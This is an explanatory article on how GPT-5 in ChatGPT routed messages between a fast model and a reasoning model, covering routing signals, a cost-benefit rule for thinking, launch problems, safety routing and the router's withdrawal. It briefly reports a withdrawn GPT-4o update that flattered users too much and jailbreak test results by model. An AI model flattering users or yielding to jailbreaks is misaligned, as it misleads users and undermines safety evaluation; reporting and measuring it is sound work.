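# GPT-5's router: how OpenAI combined fast and reasoning models in one system

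## What did GPT-5 combine, and why?

GPT-5 is an AI system that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 as the new default in its chatbot, ChatGPT. It combined several language models. A fast model answered most messages immediately, a slower reasoning model worked through harder ones before replying, and a router read each message and decided which model should answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical and safety document published with the release, calls GPT-5 "a unified system". OpenAI withdrew the router in stages over the following year.

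### Answering at once and thinking first

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It generates its output one token at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a longer output costs more and takes longer.

A fast model starts its reply with the first token it generates. Suppose it is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3. If it opens with the number, it gives its answer before doing any working. An easy wrong answer is 17, which is 100 minus the 50 even numbers and the 33 multiples of 3. A reasoning model can write out the same subtraction privately, add back the 16 multiples of 6 that were subtracted twice, and then reply with 33. Fast models can also show their steps, and often do, but they do so in the reply, without a long period of trial and correction first.

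Dan Shipper, the head of the media company Every, had early access to GPT-5 and saw the difference that reasoning made. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* reports that he gave it a photograph of a passage from a novel to explain. It sometimes confidently made things up when it answered without reasoning, but its answer was accurate when he told it to "think longer".

The written working is called a chain of thought, and the idea predates the models that specialise in it. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison traces it to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, a May 2022 paper that introduced the trick of telling a model to "think step by step". With o1, released in preview in September 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason this way instead of relying on a prompt. The model attempts many problems, a scoring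 procedure rewards successful attempts, and training makes the kinds of working that earned rewards more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct chains of thought in advance. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one was failing.

OpenAI gave few details of the procedure. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more about how it trained its own model, R1-Zero. According to slides from a Stanford (2026) lecture course, the model produced 16 answers to each question and was rewarded for correct ones. As training went on, its accuracy rose and it wrote more before answering.

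Until o1, OpenAI had improved its models mostly by using more computation in training. Reasoning models also benefit from inference-time compute, the computation used while answering a question. OpenAI illustrated this with the AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. On the 2024 papers, GPT-4o, the fast model of the day, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. A model can therefore use more computation on an answer through a longer chain of thought or many parallel attempts, and GPT-5 came to use both.

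Extra thinking did not improve every kind of answer. OpenAI also had human trainers compare unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and the preview version of o1. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some natural language tasks. The basic reason to keep both kinds of model available was that a reasoning model was slower and more expensive, and no better for some requests.

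### The menu that GPT-5 replaced

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users had to choose which model to use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), names five models that GPT-5 replaced. Three of them answered without a hidden chain of thought: GPT-4o, the general-purpose default; GPT-4.1, which OpenAI recommended for coding; and GPT-4.5, a very large model that it promoted for writing and conversation. The other two, o3 and the smaller, cheaper o4-mini, were reasoning models. Subscribers to the most expensive plan also had o3-pro, a version of o3 that worked for longer.

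The model names gave users little help in choosing. *GPT-4o* and *o4-mini* have similar names but were different kinds of model. *OpenAI Model Differentiation 101*, a user's guide from mid-2025, explains that the "o" in GPT-4o stood for "omni", for its handling of images and sound, while o1 was reportedly short for "OpenAI-1". The guide recommended o3 for most questions, GPT-4o for quick chats and images, o3-pro for the hardest problems and GPT-4.5 for certain creative work. That advice had to be adjusted for people on the $20 plan, who had to ration about 100 o3 messages a week. One reader of the guide said they needed a minute or two to work out whether its list of four reasoning options ran from least compute to most or the reverse.

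When OpenAI released o1-preview, users had to select it by hand, but the company announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it was working to let ChatGPT pick the right model for each prompt. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly committed to this on 12 February 2025 in a roadmap posted on X. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he wrote, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*. He promised a return to "magic unified intelligence". He said GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought, and GPT-5 would bring the o-series and the GPT series together in systems that "know when to think for a long time or not". Free users would have unlimited access to GPT-5, and subscribers would get it at higher levels of intelligence.

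Within two months, OpenAI changed the plan and delayed GPT-5. It had meant to fold o3 into GPT-5 without releasing it separately, but on 4 April Altman announced that o3 and o4-mini would come out on their own, as The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* reported. His reasons included the chance to make GPT-5 much better than first planned and the need for enough computing capacity to meet expected demand. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* also quotes him as saying that smooth integration had proved "harder than we thought it was going to be". The separate releases added two models to the menu he had promised to abolish.

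At a press briefing on 6 August, the day before the launch, Altman called the old model picker a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Much of the briefing was about GPT-5's ability, and he told reporters that talking to it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). According to Platformer, he also joked that answers came so quickly he worried the model had missed something.

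OpenAI most often gave simplicity as the reason, and cost was another. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*, reported that ChatGPT would send the prompts of 700 million weekly users to whichever version balanced cost and delay against capability. He expected OpenAI to need fewer tokens on some requests to serve everyone. When users choose models from a menu, they can waste computation on easy questions or miss out on ability that would help with hard ones. A subscriber who leaves the menu on o3 waits through long reasoning about a recipe and uses up message allowance, while OpenAI has to supply the extra computation. Someone who never opens the menu gets GPT-4o's first attempt at a tax problem.

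Free users were the largest group who stood to gain. OpenAI had opened o3-mini, a reasoning model, to free accounts in January 2025, so Goldman's report that GPT-5 gave them their first access to one is not quite right. But free users had to know that o3-mini existed and choose it, while GPT-5 could reason without being asked.

### The models behind the name

In the system card, OpenAI suggested thinking of each GPT-5 model as the successor to an older one. The table below lists these pairs and where each GPT-5 model was available at launch. A "mini" or "nano" model is a smaller version that costs less to run and is generally less capable.

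| Earlier model | GPT-5 model | Kind | Where people could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Fast | ChatGPT; API, as gpt-5-chat-latest |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | Fast | ChatGPT, after a user reached the usage limit |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning | ChatGPT; API, as gpt-5 |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Reasoning | ChatGPT, after a user reached the usage limit; API, as gpt-5-mini |
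| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | Reasoning | API only, as gpt-5-nano |
| o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | Reasoning, with parallel compute | ChatGPT only, on higher-priced plans |

The six names refer to five models, because the pro version is gpt-5-thinking running with what OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute, which is similar to the many-attempts method it had tried with o1. The list includes no successor to GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.5, although OpenAI removed both from the default menu when it launched GPT-5.

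The inclusion of gpt-5-main is surprising given the roadmap. Altman had said that GPT-4.5 would be the last model without a chain of thought, but six months later OpenAI shipped gpt-5-main, which also lacked one, and gave it most of ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI had unified the point of entry but kept the old division between GPT-4o and o3 behind it, under new names.

Paying users could still select "GPT-5 Thinking" from the menu and bypass the router, and Pro subscribers could also select "GPT-5 Pro". Everyone else could type a phrase such as "think hard about this", which was one of several factors in the router's choice of model.

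### GPT-5 in ChatGPT and GPT-5 in the API

The name GPT-5 meant different things in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets developers' programs send text to a model and receive its output. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) states that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of reasoning, non-reasoning and router models, whereas the API's gpt-5 was the reasoning model alone. Without a router, developers chose the model and its size themselves. They also set its reasoning effort, meaning how much it should think before answering, to minimal, low, medium or high. Simon Willison, who had tested the models for two weeks before release, called the ChatGPT version "a weird hybrid" in *GPT-5* (2025) and found the API simpler.

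At the minimal setting, the API model did very little reasoning and replied quickly, but OpenAI noted that it was a different model from ChatGPT's fast one, which was sold to developers separately as gpt-5-chat-latest. Both models cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Reasoning made an answer more expensive by adding hidden tokens, which, as Willison notes, developers paid for as output. At those prices, a 200-token answer costs a fifth of a cent. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer costs just over five cents, 26 times as much.

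The double use of the name also matters for reading the launch results, because GPT-5's improvement over its predecessor depended on which GPT-5 model answered. OpenAI advertised 94.6% for GPT-5 on the 2025 AIME, against 88.9% for o3 and 46.4% for GPT-4.1, a model without reasoning. The 94.6% belongs to the reasoning model at high effort, a setting that OpenAI described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience, and messages sent to gpt-5-main were answered by a different model. In the system card's results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without web access and gpt-5-main answered 46%, barely ahead of GPT-4o's 44%.

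### A router or a single model

To offer both quick and slow answers through one entry point, OpenAI kept separate models and put a router in front of them. The alternative is a single model that can either answer at once or think first. OpenAI's rival Anthropic was already close to this design in mid-2025. *OpenAI Model Differentiation 101* contrasts ChatGPT's menu with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which had no separate reasoning versions and switched to reasoning automatically.

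In a single-model design, the model can decide how much to reason, if training has taught it when reasoning is worthwhile, or a person can decide with a setting. OpenAI's API model partly followed the second approach. It covered everything from almost no reasoning to a great deal, and the developer chose the level.

Routing has practical advantages. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Anyscale, told Goldman that it is hard to build one model that is best at everything, and that a company with several can upgrade one without disturbing the rest or retraining a giant model. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, added that it lets a company keep using older models, though this matters less for GPT-5, whose models were all new. Jiaxuan You also warned that making a router work well is "very nontrivial", and compared it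 to building Amazon's recommendation system. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, wrote that OpenAI had resorted to a router because it could not train one super-large model. He nonetheless expected the field to alternate between routing among specialised models and consolidating them.

OpenAI presented the router as provisional. In both the launch announcement and the system card, it said it planned to integrate the system's capabilities into a single model "in the near future", but gave no date. About a year later, in August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that the same model now gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers both instant answers and deeper reasoning.

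## How did the system decide how much to think?

Suppose someone using ChatGPT in August 2025 was chatting about holiday plans, then asked which of two mortgages would cost less over ten years. GPT-5's router had to pick a model for that message. If it picked the reasoning model, another setting, called reasoning effort, controlled how long the model thought.

### From message to model

OpenAI said the router considered conversation type, complexity, tool needs and explicit intent. It defined none of these factors and gave an example only of explicit intent, the phrase "think hard about this". On a natural reading, the mortgage question differs from the holiday chat on the first three factors because it is about personal finance, takes several steps of arithmetic, and may call for a web search or a short program. The user could add explicit intent by typing the phrase. In the launch post,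 OpenAI told paying users that such wording would "ensure" reasoning, which makes it sound more like an override than one of four factors.

The router then sent the message to gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking. In a September 2025 post reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that routing happened message by message and that any switch away from the default model was temporary. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. If the user's next message was about what to pack, the router chose again and could return to the fast model.

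Usage limits could change which model answered, regardless of the question. According to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), free users could send 10 GPT-5 messages every five hours, and subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could send 80 every three hours, before ChatGPT switched them to the mini models. A free user's eleventh message within five hours would therefore go to a weaker model than the first, even if the question was harder.

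The gap between the mini model and the full reasoning model depended on the subject. OpenAI measured 22% accuracy for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA's factual questions, less than half the full model's score. It reported 91.1% for the mini model on the 2025 AIME mathematics papers, 3.5 points below the full model. The switch would probably reduce accuracy less on the mortgage arithmetic than on a question about an obscure date.

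### What OpenAI trained the router on

OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals from real use. It named three, each of which can be misleading: when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness.

If someone gets a poor answer from the fast model and switches to GPT-5 Thinking, the router can learn that similar messages need more thought. But according to OpenAI's release notes, only paying users had the model picker at launch, so free users could contribute little evidence of this kind. Most subscribers weren't in the habit of switching either. Only 7% of Plus subscribers had been using reasoning models before the router arrived, according to figures from Altman in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A switch is also ambiguous, since the user may have disliked the tone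 of an answer or grown tired of waiting. And people who don't notice a mistake in a confident answer have no reason to switch, so the mistake may not show up in the data.

Preference rates reflect anything people like in an answer, including flattery and speed. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that making a model less sycophantic can reduce user satisfaction, and earlier in 2025 it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that made the model too agreeable. Flattery probably gave neither GPT-5 model much of an advantage, because they scored similarly on OpenAI's sycophancy test (0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking, where lower is better). Speed is a bigger worry, because a router that learned only from preferences could come to favour the fast model on questions where people like a quick answer and cannot easily check it.

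Correctness is closer to what the router should optimize for, but someone has to determine which answers are correct. That is possible for the mortgage question, but a request for holiday ideas has no right answer. OpenAI has not explained how it measured correctness for the router. In its tests of factual accuracy on realistic ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a language model with web access as the grader, and human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more factual errors than the humans did, so the other 25% were not all the grader's mistakes. Still, with that much disagreement in a careful evaluation, correctness signals from everyday traffic are likely to be noisy.

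Live use is also hard to learn from because a user normally sees only one answer. If the fast model gets the mortgage question wrong, OpenAI can't tell from that whether the reasoning model would have got it right. Researchers avoid this problem by running both models on the same training questions. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a router that learns to choose the slow model from questions that only the slow model answers correctly, and to choose the fast model wherever the fast model succeeds. Training ignores questions that both get wrong. *HRBench* (2026) describes a similar method, which labels each question with the mode that answers it correctly using the least compute. OpenAI may have run similar comparisons on a sample of messages, but it has not said so.

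OpenAI has also not published the router's architecture, the thresholds at which it switched models, or its error rate. The router may have been a small classifier that used features of the text, or a language model prompted to choose quickly between the models before the answer began. Researchers have built routers of both kinds. Without an error rate, nobody outside OpenAI can say how often questions like the mortgage one went to the wrong model.

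### When thinking is worth its cost

At the launch, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that GPT-5 "aims to think just the perfect amount", according to TechRepublic's *GPT-5 Brings Multimodal and Context-Aware AI to Developers and Businesses*. Research on routing has a standard model for defining that amount, but OpenAI has not said that its router worked this way.

The rule is to think when the expected gain in the value of the answer exceeds the extra cost in computation and waiting. Let *V* be the value of a correct answer, *p* the chance that the fast model is correct, *q* the chance that the reasoning model is correct, and *c* the extra cost of thinking. Answering at once is worth *V* × *p* on average, and thinking is worth *V* × *q* − *c*. Thinking is therefore the better choice when

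*V* × (*q* − *p*) > *c*.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 units and thinking carries a penalty of 1. If thinking raises the chance of success on a hard question from 60% to 85%, it gains 2.5 units, more than the penalty, so the system should think. On an easy question, where the chance rises from 97% to 98%, thinking gains only 0.1 units, so the system should answer at once. If the penalty rises to 3, perhaps because computing capacity is scarce, the system should answer the hard question without thinking too. The table shows two more cases.

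| Question | Correct at once | Correct after thinking | Gain | Choice if thinking costs 1 | Choice if thinking costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 98% | 0.1 | Answer at once | Answer at once |
| Hard | 60% | 85% | 2.5 | Think | Answer at once |
| Harder, but thinking helps a lot | 20% | 70% | 5.0 | Think | Think |
| Almost out of reach | 2% | 5% | 0.3 | Answer at once | Answer at once |

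The decision boundary between using the fast model and using the reasoning model is at *c* / *V*. With these numbers, thinking has to add more than 10 percentage points when its cost, *c*, is 1, and more than 30 when *c* is 3. Raising *c* from 1 to 3 therefore moves the hard question from the reasoning model to the fast model, even though the question is the same.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, derive this kind of rule by asking how to get the most correct answers from a fixed average amount of computation per question. For each question, their rule chooses the amount of computation that maximises accuracy minus a penalty proportional to the computation used. They prove that average computation never rises as the penalty rate increases, so a company can start with its budget and search for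 the rate that meets it. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves that a high enough rate sends every question to the cheapest model. If a chatbot's router follows such a rule, how often the chatbot thinks depends on the operator's budget as well as on what people ask.

This leaves room for the operator and the user to disagree. In ChatGPT's case, OpenAI paid for the computation, while the user waited for the answer and lived with any mistake. They can apply the same rule to the same question with different values of *V* and *c*, and reach different decisions. The decision also depends on the stakes. If the easy question in the table is about a drug dose, and a correct answer is worth 200 units instead of 10, the same one-point improvement is worth 2 units and justifies a cost of 1. The router's four stated inputs did not include stakes, although conversation type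 might partly reflect them.

Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to how much to think. The hardest question in the table is almost out of reach, so thinking about it is a poor use of computation. *ThinkJev* (2026) found that one router's scores picked out the decisions that thinking fixed, which were not the same as the decisions that the fast mode got wrong. OpenAI's "complexity" input would therefore be useful only as far as it predicted how much thinking would improve the answer.

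A router has to predict the improvement from reasoning before either model has answered. Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this from 16 easily computed features of a question, such as its length and whether it contains fractions, plus an uncertainty estimate from one quick model call. It matched the ideal choice more than 91% of the time on their mathematics problems, which are much less varied than ChatGPT's traffic. Some routing mistakes can do more harm than others. With a penalty of 1 for thinking, sending the hard question to the fast model loses 1.5 units of net value, while sending the easy one to the reasoning model loses 0.9. If OpenAI published an error rate, it would therefore have to report each kind of mistake separately.

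### What the choice of model changed

In OpenAI's system card, gpt-5-main answered 46% of SimpleQA questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking answered 55%. If a correct answer is worth 10 units and the extra thinking takes away 1, the nine-point gap is worth 0.9 units per question on average, less than the thinking takes away. A router using only this average would therefore send such questions to the fast model. It would do better by identifying the questions on which thinking helped most. OpenAI ran the test without web access, but ChatGPT could search the web, so the gap in normal use may have been different.

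The models also differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce content it is meant to refuse. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content and used automated graders to check whether the responses were safe. On requests about illicit activity and non-violent crime, the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, gave about 5 unsafe responses per thousand attempts, and the fast model, gpt-5-main, gave about 66. On violence prompts, the reasoning model gave about 1 and the fast model about 52. OpenAI explains the difference by saying that reasoning lets a model apply the specific policies it has been given.

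The router's choice therefore affected safety as well as accuracy. A router built to find complex questions could easily overlook a request for help with a crime, which may be short and simple to answer. Under the rule, thinking about one of these jailbreak prompts raises the chance of a safe response by 6.1 percentage points, so at a cost of 1 it is worthwhile only if a safe response is worth more than about 16 units. OpenAI would presumably value it far above that, but the router would first have to recognise the attack. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing separate routing for sensitive conversations.

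### Reasoning effort

Developers using the API controlled how much the reasoning model thought with the `reasoning_effort` parameter, which ranged from minimal to high and defaulted to medium. Some tasks gained little from extra reasoning. The parameter also affected how readily the model called tools, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with AI*, so a developer who lowered it to save time might also get fewer searches or calculations.

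The effort setting influences how many tokens the model generates but doesn't fix the number. According to OpenAI's current documentation, models adapt within each effort level, using fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. A problem can take from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands. At GPT-5's launch price, 300 reasoning tokens cost 0.3 cents and 30,000 cost 30 cents.

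Developers who need a firm limit can set a separate cap on output, but the model stops generating when it reaches the cap. If it is still reasoning then, the developer pays for the reasoning and gets no visible answer. OpenAI recommends that developers leave room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

The same effort setting can also mean different things on different models. According to Microsoft's reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort, while GPT-5.1 defaults to "none" and does no reasoning. A developer who had never set the parameter would therefore have turned reasoning off by switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. In *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI advises developers to try both their old setting and the one below it, because the newer model can often match the earlier quality with fewer tokens.

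GPT-5 pro gave gpt-5-thinking extra computation in parallel. Parallel attempts can multiply the computation with a smaller increase in waiting time than higher effort, which produces a longer chain of thought and makes the user wait for every extra token. OpenAI has not disclosed how many attempts GPT-5 pro made or how it combined them.

Majority voting, one of the methods OpenAI had tried with o1, shows why this can help. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent attempt is right 60% of the time. The majority of five attempts is then right about 68% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Extra attempts help when the right answer is already the model's most likely one, and a better way of selecting among them can help in other cases too.

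OpenAI compared GPT-5 pro, which uses more computation, with GPT-5 Thinking on more than 1,000 economically valuable, real-world reasoning prompts. Outside experts preferred pro 67.8% of the time, and it made 22% fewer major errors. According to Microsoft's page, the original gpt-5-pro ran only at high effort in the API. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI made pro a separate mode, so developers could combine it with the effort level of their choice.

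### Thinking time in ChatGPT

At launch, ChatGPT users could not control how long GPT-5 thought, though paying users could choose GPT-5 Thinking. On 17 September 2025, OpenAI added a thinking-time setting, which it described in its *ChatGPT release notes* as a response to complaints that answers could take too long. Plus and Business users could choose Standard or Extended. Subscribers to Pro, the most expensive individual plan, also got Light, the quickest option, and Heavy, the most thorough.

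The setting appeared only when a user manually selected the reasoning model, and ChatGPT saved the choice for later messages. Standard became the default for everyone. The previous default for Plus subscribers was the level now called Extended, so those who didn't change the setting got less thinking than before.

The amounts of thinking behind the labels changed again in early 2026, when ChatGPT was using GPT-5.2. On 10 January, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for Standard and Light because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally reduced Extended as well. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February. The next day it restored Extended to its earlier level, after 25 days in which subscribers using that setting had got less thinking than OpenAI intended.

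The deliberate cuts in effect gave waiting time more weight in the routing rule. That may suit most people most of the time, but a subscriber with a difficult question could not tell from the menu that the weighting had changed. OpenAI said it periodically adjusts these defaults based on experiments and tunes each model separately, so thinking times are not directly comparable between models. The Extended setting may therefore have meant different amounts of thinking on GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, even when both worked as OpenAI intended.

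## What went wrong at launch, and what became of the router?

On 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5's launch, Sam Altman told users that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been out of service "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). By then people were sharing examples of GPT-5 getting simple mathematics and geography wrong, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. Many also wanted GPT-4o back, which fixing the router could not achieve.

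### The first week

Altman did not say how many messages the outage affected or what ChatGPT did with them. Axios reported that some queries had failed to reach the reasoning model, which fits his description. With the router down, gpt-5-main would have answered hard questions immediately. OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 largely on the reasoning model's scores, so people who tried to check those claims on launch day may have been testing gpt-5-main instead.

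In the same post, Altman also announced changes to the decision boundary between the fast model and the reasoning model. He said the changes should help users "get the right model more often", which implies that the boundary was badly placed even when the router was working. He did not say which model was getting too many messages. The simple mistakes suggest that it was the fast model. But *OpenAI Partially Rolls Back GPT-5, Restores GPT-4o for Subscribers*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, also lists slow responses among the early criticisms, so the router may have been sending some messages to a model that was too weak and others to one that was too slow.

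Some of the poor answers probably weren't caused by routing. Axios judged that GPT-5's non-reasoning model, gpt-5-main, was much less of an advance than its reasoning model. OpenAI's SimpleQA results support that judgment, since gpt-5-main scored only two points more than GPT-4o. Even a perfect router would have sent most everyday messages to the non-reasoning model.

Users could not easily tell these causes apart, because ChatGPT did not show which model had written an answer. A wrong answer could mean that the reasoning model had failed, or that the router had never used it. Users of earlier models may have lacked this information too. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models dated from around 2018, and that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4 had also used a router. The uneven rollout added to the confusion. A day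 after launch, a writer for 9to5Mac (2025) had GPT-5 on an iPhone but still GPT-4o on the Mac and the web. Altman blamed the slow rollout on its scale and mentioned that API traffic had roughly doubled in 24 hours, but he did not link this to the router's failure.

People who used the reasoning model reported better results. Early testers had praised GPT-5, and Axios found it strongest at coding, especially at turning an idea into a website or an app. Dan Shipper had also got a more accurate answer with reasoning before the launch. On launch day, the outage kept the stronger model from answering some questions, so the examples from that day were weak evidence for the conclusion of the critic Gary Marcus, who took the disappointment as proof that scaling up models would not lead to human-level AI.

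By 12 August OpenAI had responded to each of the main complaints.

| Complaint | What OpenAI acknowledged | Remedy by 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 made simple mistakes on launch day | The router had been down | Repaired the router |
| Messages went to the wrong model | The decision boundary needed changes | Adjusted the boundary, let users choose Auto, Fast or Thinking, and raised the Plus limit to 3,000 Thinking messages a week |
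| Users could not see which model had answered | ChatGPT should be more open about it | Showed the model's name when a user hovered over the control for regenerating an answer |
| GPT-4o had disappeared | Some subscribers still wanted it | Returned GPT-4o to paying users' menus |

The new limit was 15 times the 200 messages a week that Plus subscribers had at launch, or more than 400 a day. Few people would reach it, so most subscribers could now select Thinking for everything if they were willing to wait. Altman still expected most users to want Auto, which let the router choose. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* argued that OpenAI had moved the complexity back to the user. Five days after removing the old menu, OpenAI had given paying users a new one with three GPT-5 modes and some of the older models.

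### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had described gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor, but many users did not accept it as a replacement. They were used to GPT-4o's manner as well as its abilities, and they had lost it without warning. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, was concerned about how attached some users were to it. Altman wrote that people's attachment to AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, Axios reported. He also worried that an AI might reinforce the delusions of users in a fragile state.

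Altman promised plenty of notice before any later retirement, but OpenAI gave 15 days' notice for GPT-4o. It announced on 29 January 2026 that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, according to OpenAI's model release notes. It retired GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking on the same day. Those were the two models the router had chosen between at launch, and they lasted about six months in ChatGPT, while the router remained in use with their successors.

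OpenAI later adopted a more predictable schedule for retiring models. According to its June 2026 notes, models will generally remain in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor comes out. Complaints have continued. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans of GPT-5.6 considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. OpenAI had removed automatic switching for most individual users by then, so routing cannot have been the main cause of that dispute.

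### Routing for safety

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would also use the router to send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. By the end of the month, people who had chosen GPT-4o were noticing that the replies sometimes changed character in the middle of a chat.

OpenAI's Nick Turley said the company was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for those topics. He compared this to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to a reasoning model.

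The comparison left out what users objected to. Users could bypass the ordinary router by selecting a model, but the safety router overrode that selection. Subscribers complained that they were paying for access to GPT-4o, that OpenAI was replacing it without telling them, and that adults should be able to choose which model they talk to. ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but that helped only users who already suspected a switch.

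OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overriding the user's choice of model in some cases. Its reasoning model had resisted jailbreaks far better than its fast one, and a person in crisis is unlikely to choose a model for its safety record. But a message about grief, or a scene in a novel, can resemble a message from someone in danger. OpenAI did not publish how often the safety router switched models or how often it did so needlessly, so it is hard to judge whether the protection was worth the intrusion.

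On 3 October OpenAI began sending sensitive messages from users on Auto, or on any model without reasoning, to GPT-5 Instant so that people got help sooner. It had trained the fast model, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognise and respond to distress. OpenAI said the model now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions, but the note announcing the change gave no test results. If OpenAI was right, further training had made the extra reasoning unnecessary, at least for this kind of conversation.

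The update made replies faster but did not resolve the objection about choice. GPT-4o has no reasoning mode, so a subscriber who selected it and wrote something sensitive would still get a reply from GPT-5.

### The December withdrawal

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Their messages then went to GPT-5.2 Instant, which The Decoder called the fastest and cheapest model in the new series, unless they selected reasoning from a menu. During its four months, the router had been the main way for free users to get a reasoning model without knowing that one existed.

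OpenAI said it wanted to give users more choice. WIRED, whose reporting The Decoder summarised, pointed to other motives. Reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run, and people disliked waiting for them. An unnamed source also told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's number of daily users.

User choice does not explain the decision very well, because paying users kept automatic switching as an option for another nine months and OpenAI could have offered free users the same. Cost and waiting time explain why it treated the two groups differently, since free users bring in less money and may have less patience with slow answers. The claim about daily users is less certain because it comes from a single source, and the number of daily users also depends on rival products, the time of year and OpenAI's other changes that autumn.

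The Decoder argued that OpenAI should have taught people that a slower answer is often better. That would have helped users with difficult questions, but many questions people ask ChatGPT are easy, and for those it is reasonable to prefer a quick answer.

The router had increased the use of reasoning. On 10 August 2025, three days after the launch, Altman posted on X that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Later accounts differ about the period covered, but the figures compare the old menu with the router's first weekend, so they don't show how people used ChatGPT by December.

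The figures also count people rather than messages, so a free user who got one reasoned answer and 20 quick ones that day would count towards the 7%. The Plus figure probably includes both subscribers whose messages the router sent to GPT-5 Thinking and those who selected it themselves, perhaps out of curiosity about a new model. Free users couldn't select it at launch, so most of the rise among them must have come from the router.

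### From two models to one

OpenAI had begun to build some of the router's work into the fast model while the router was still running for everyone. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, could think before answering harder questions and answer easier ones immediately, which the company called adaptive reasoning. This is self-routing, in which a model learns when to think instead of leaving that decision to a separate component. Auto continued to choose between GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, and when it chose Instant, that model then decided whether to think.

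For paying users, the router then became less prominent. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced the main menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro. Auto became a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking" behind a Configure button, and it stayed on for people whose last chat had used Auto. According to OpenAI's help pages, during the later GPT-5.5 period ChatGPT did not always show the reasoning when Instant switched a message to Thinking and the thinking was brief. Users could therefore get a reasoned answer with no visible sign that reasoning had been used, which partly brought back the uncertainty of the launch.

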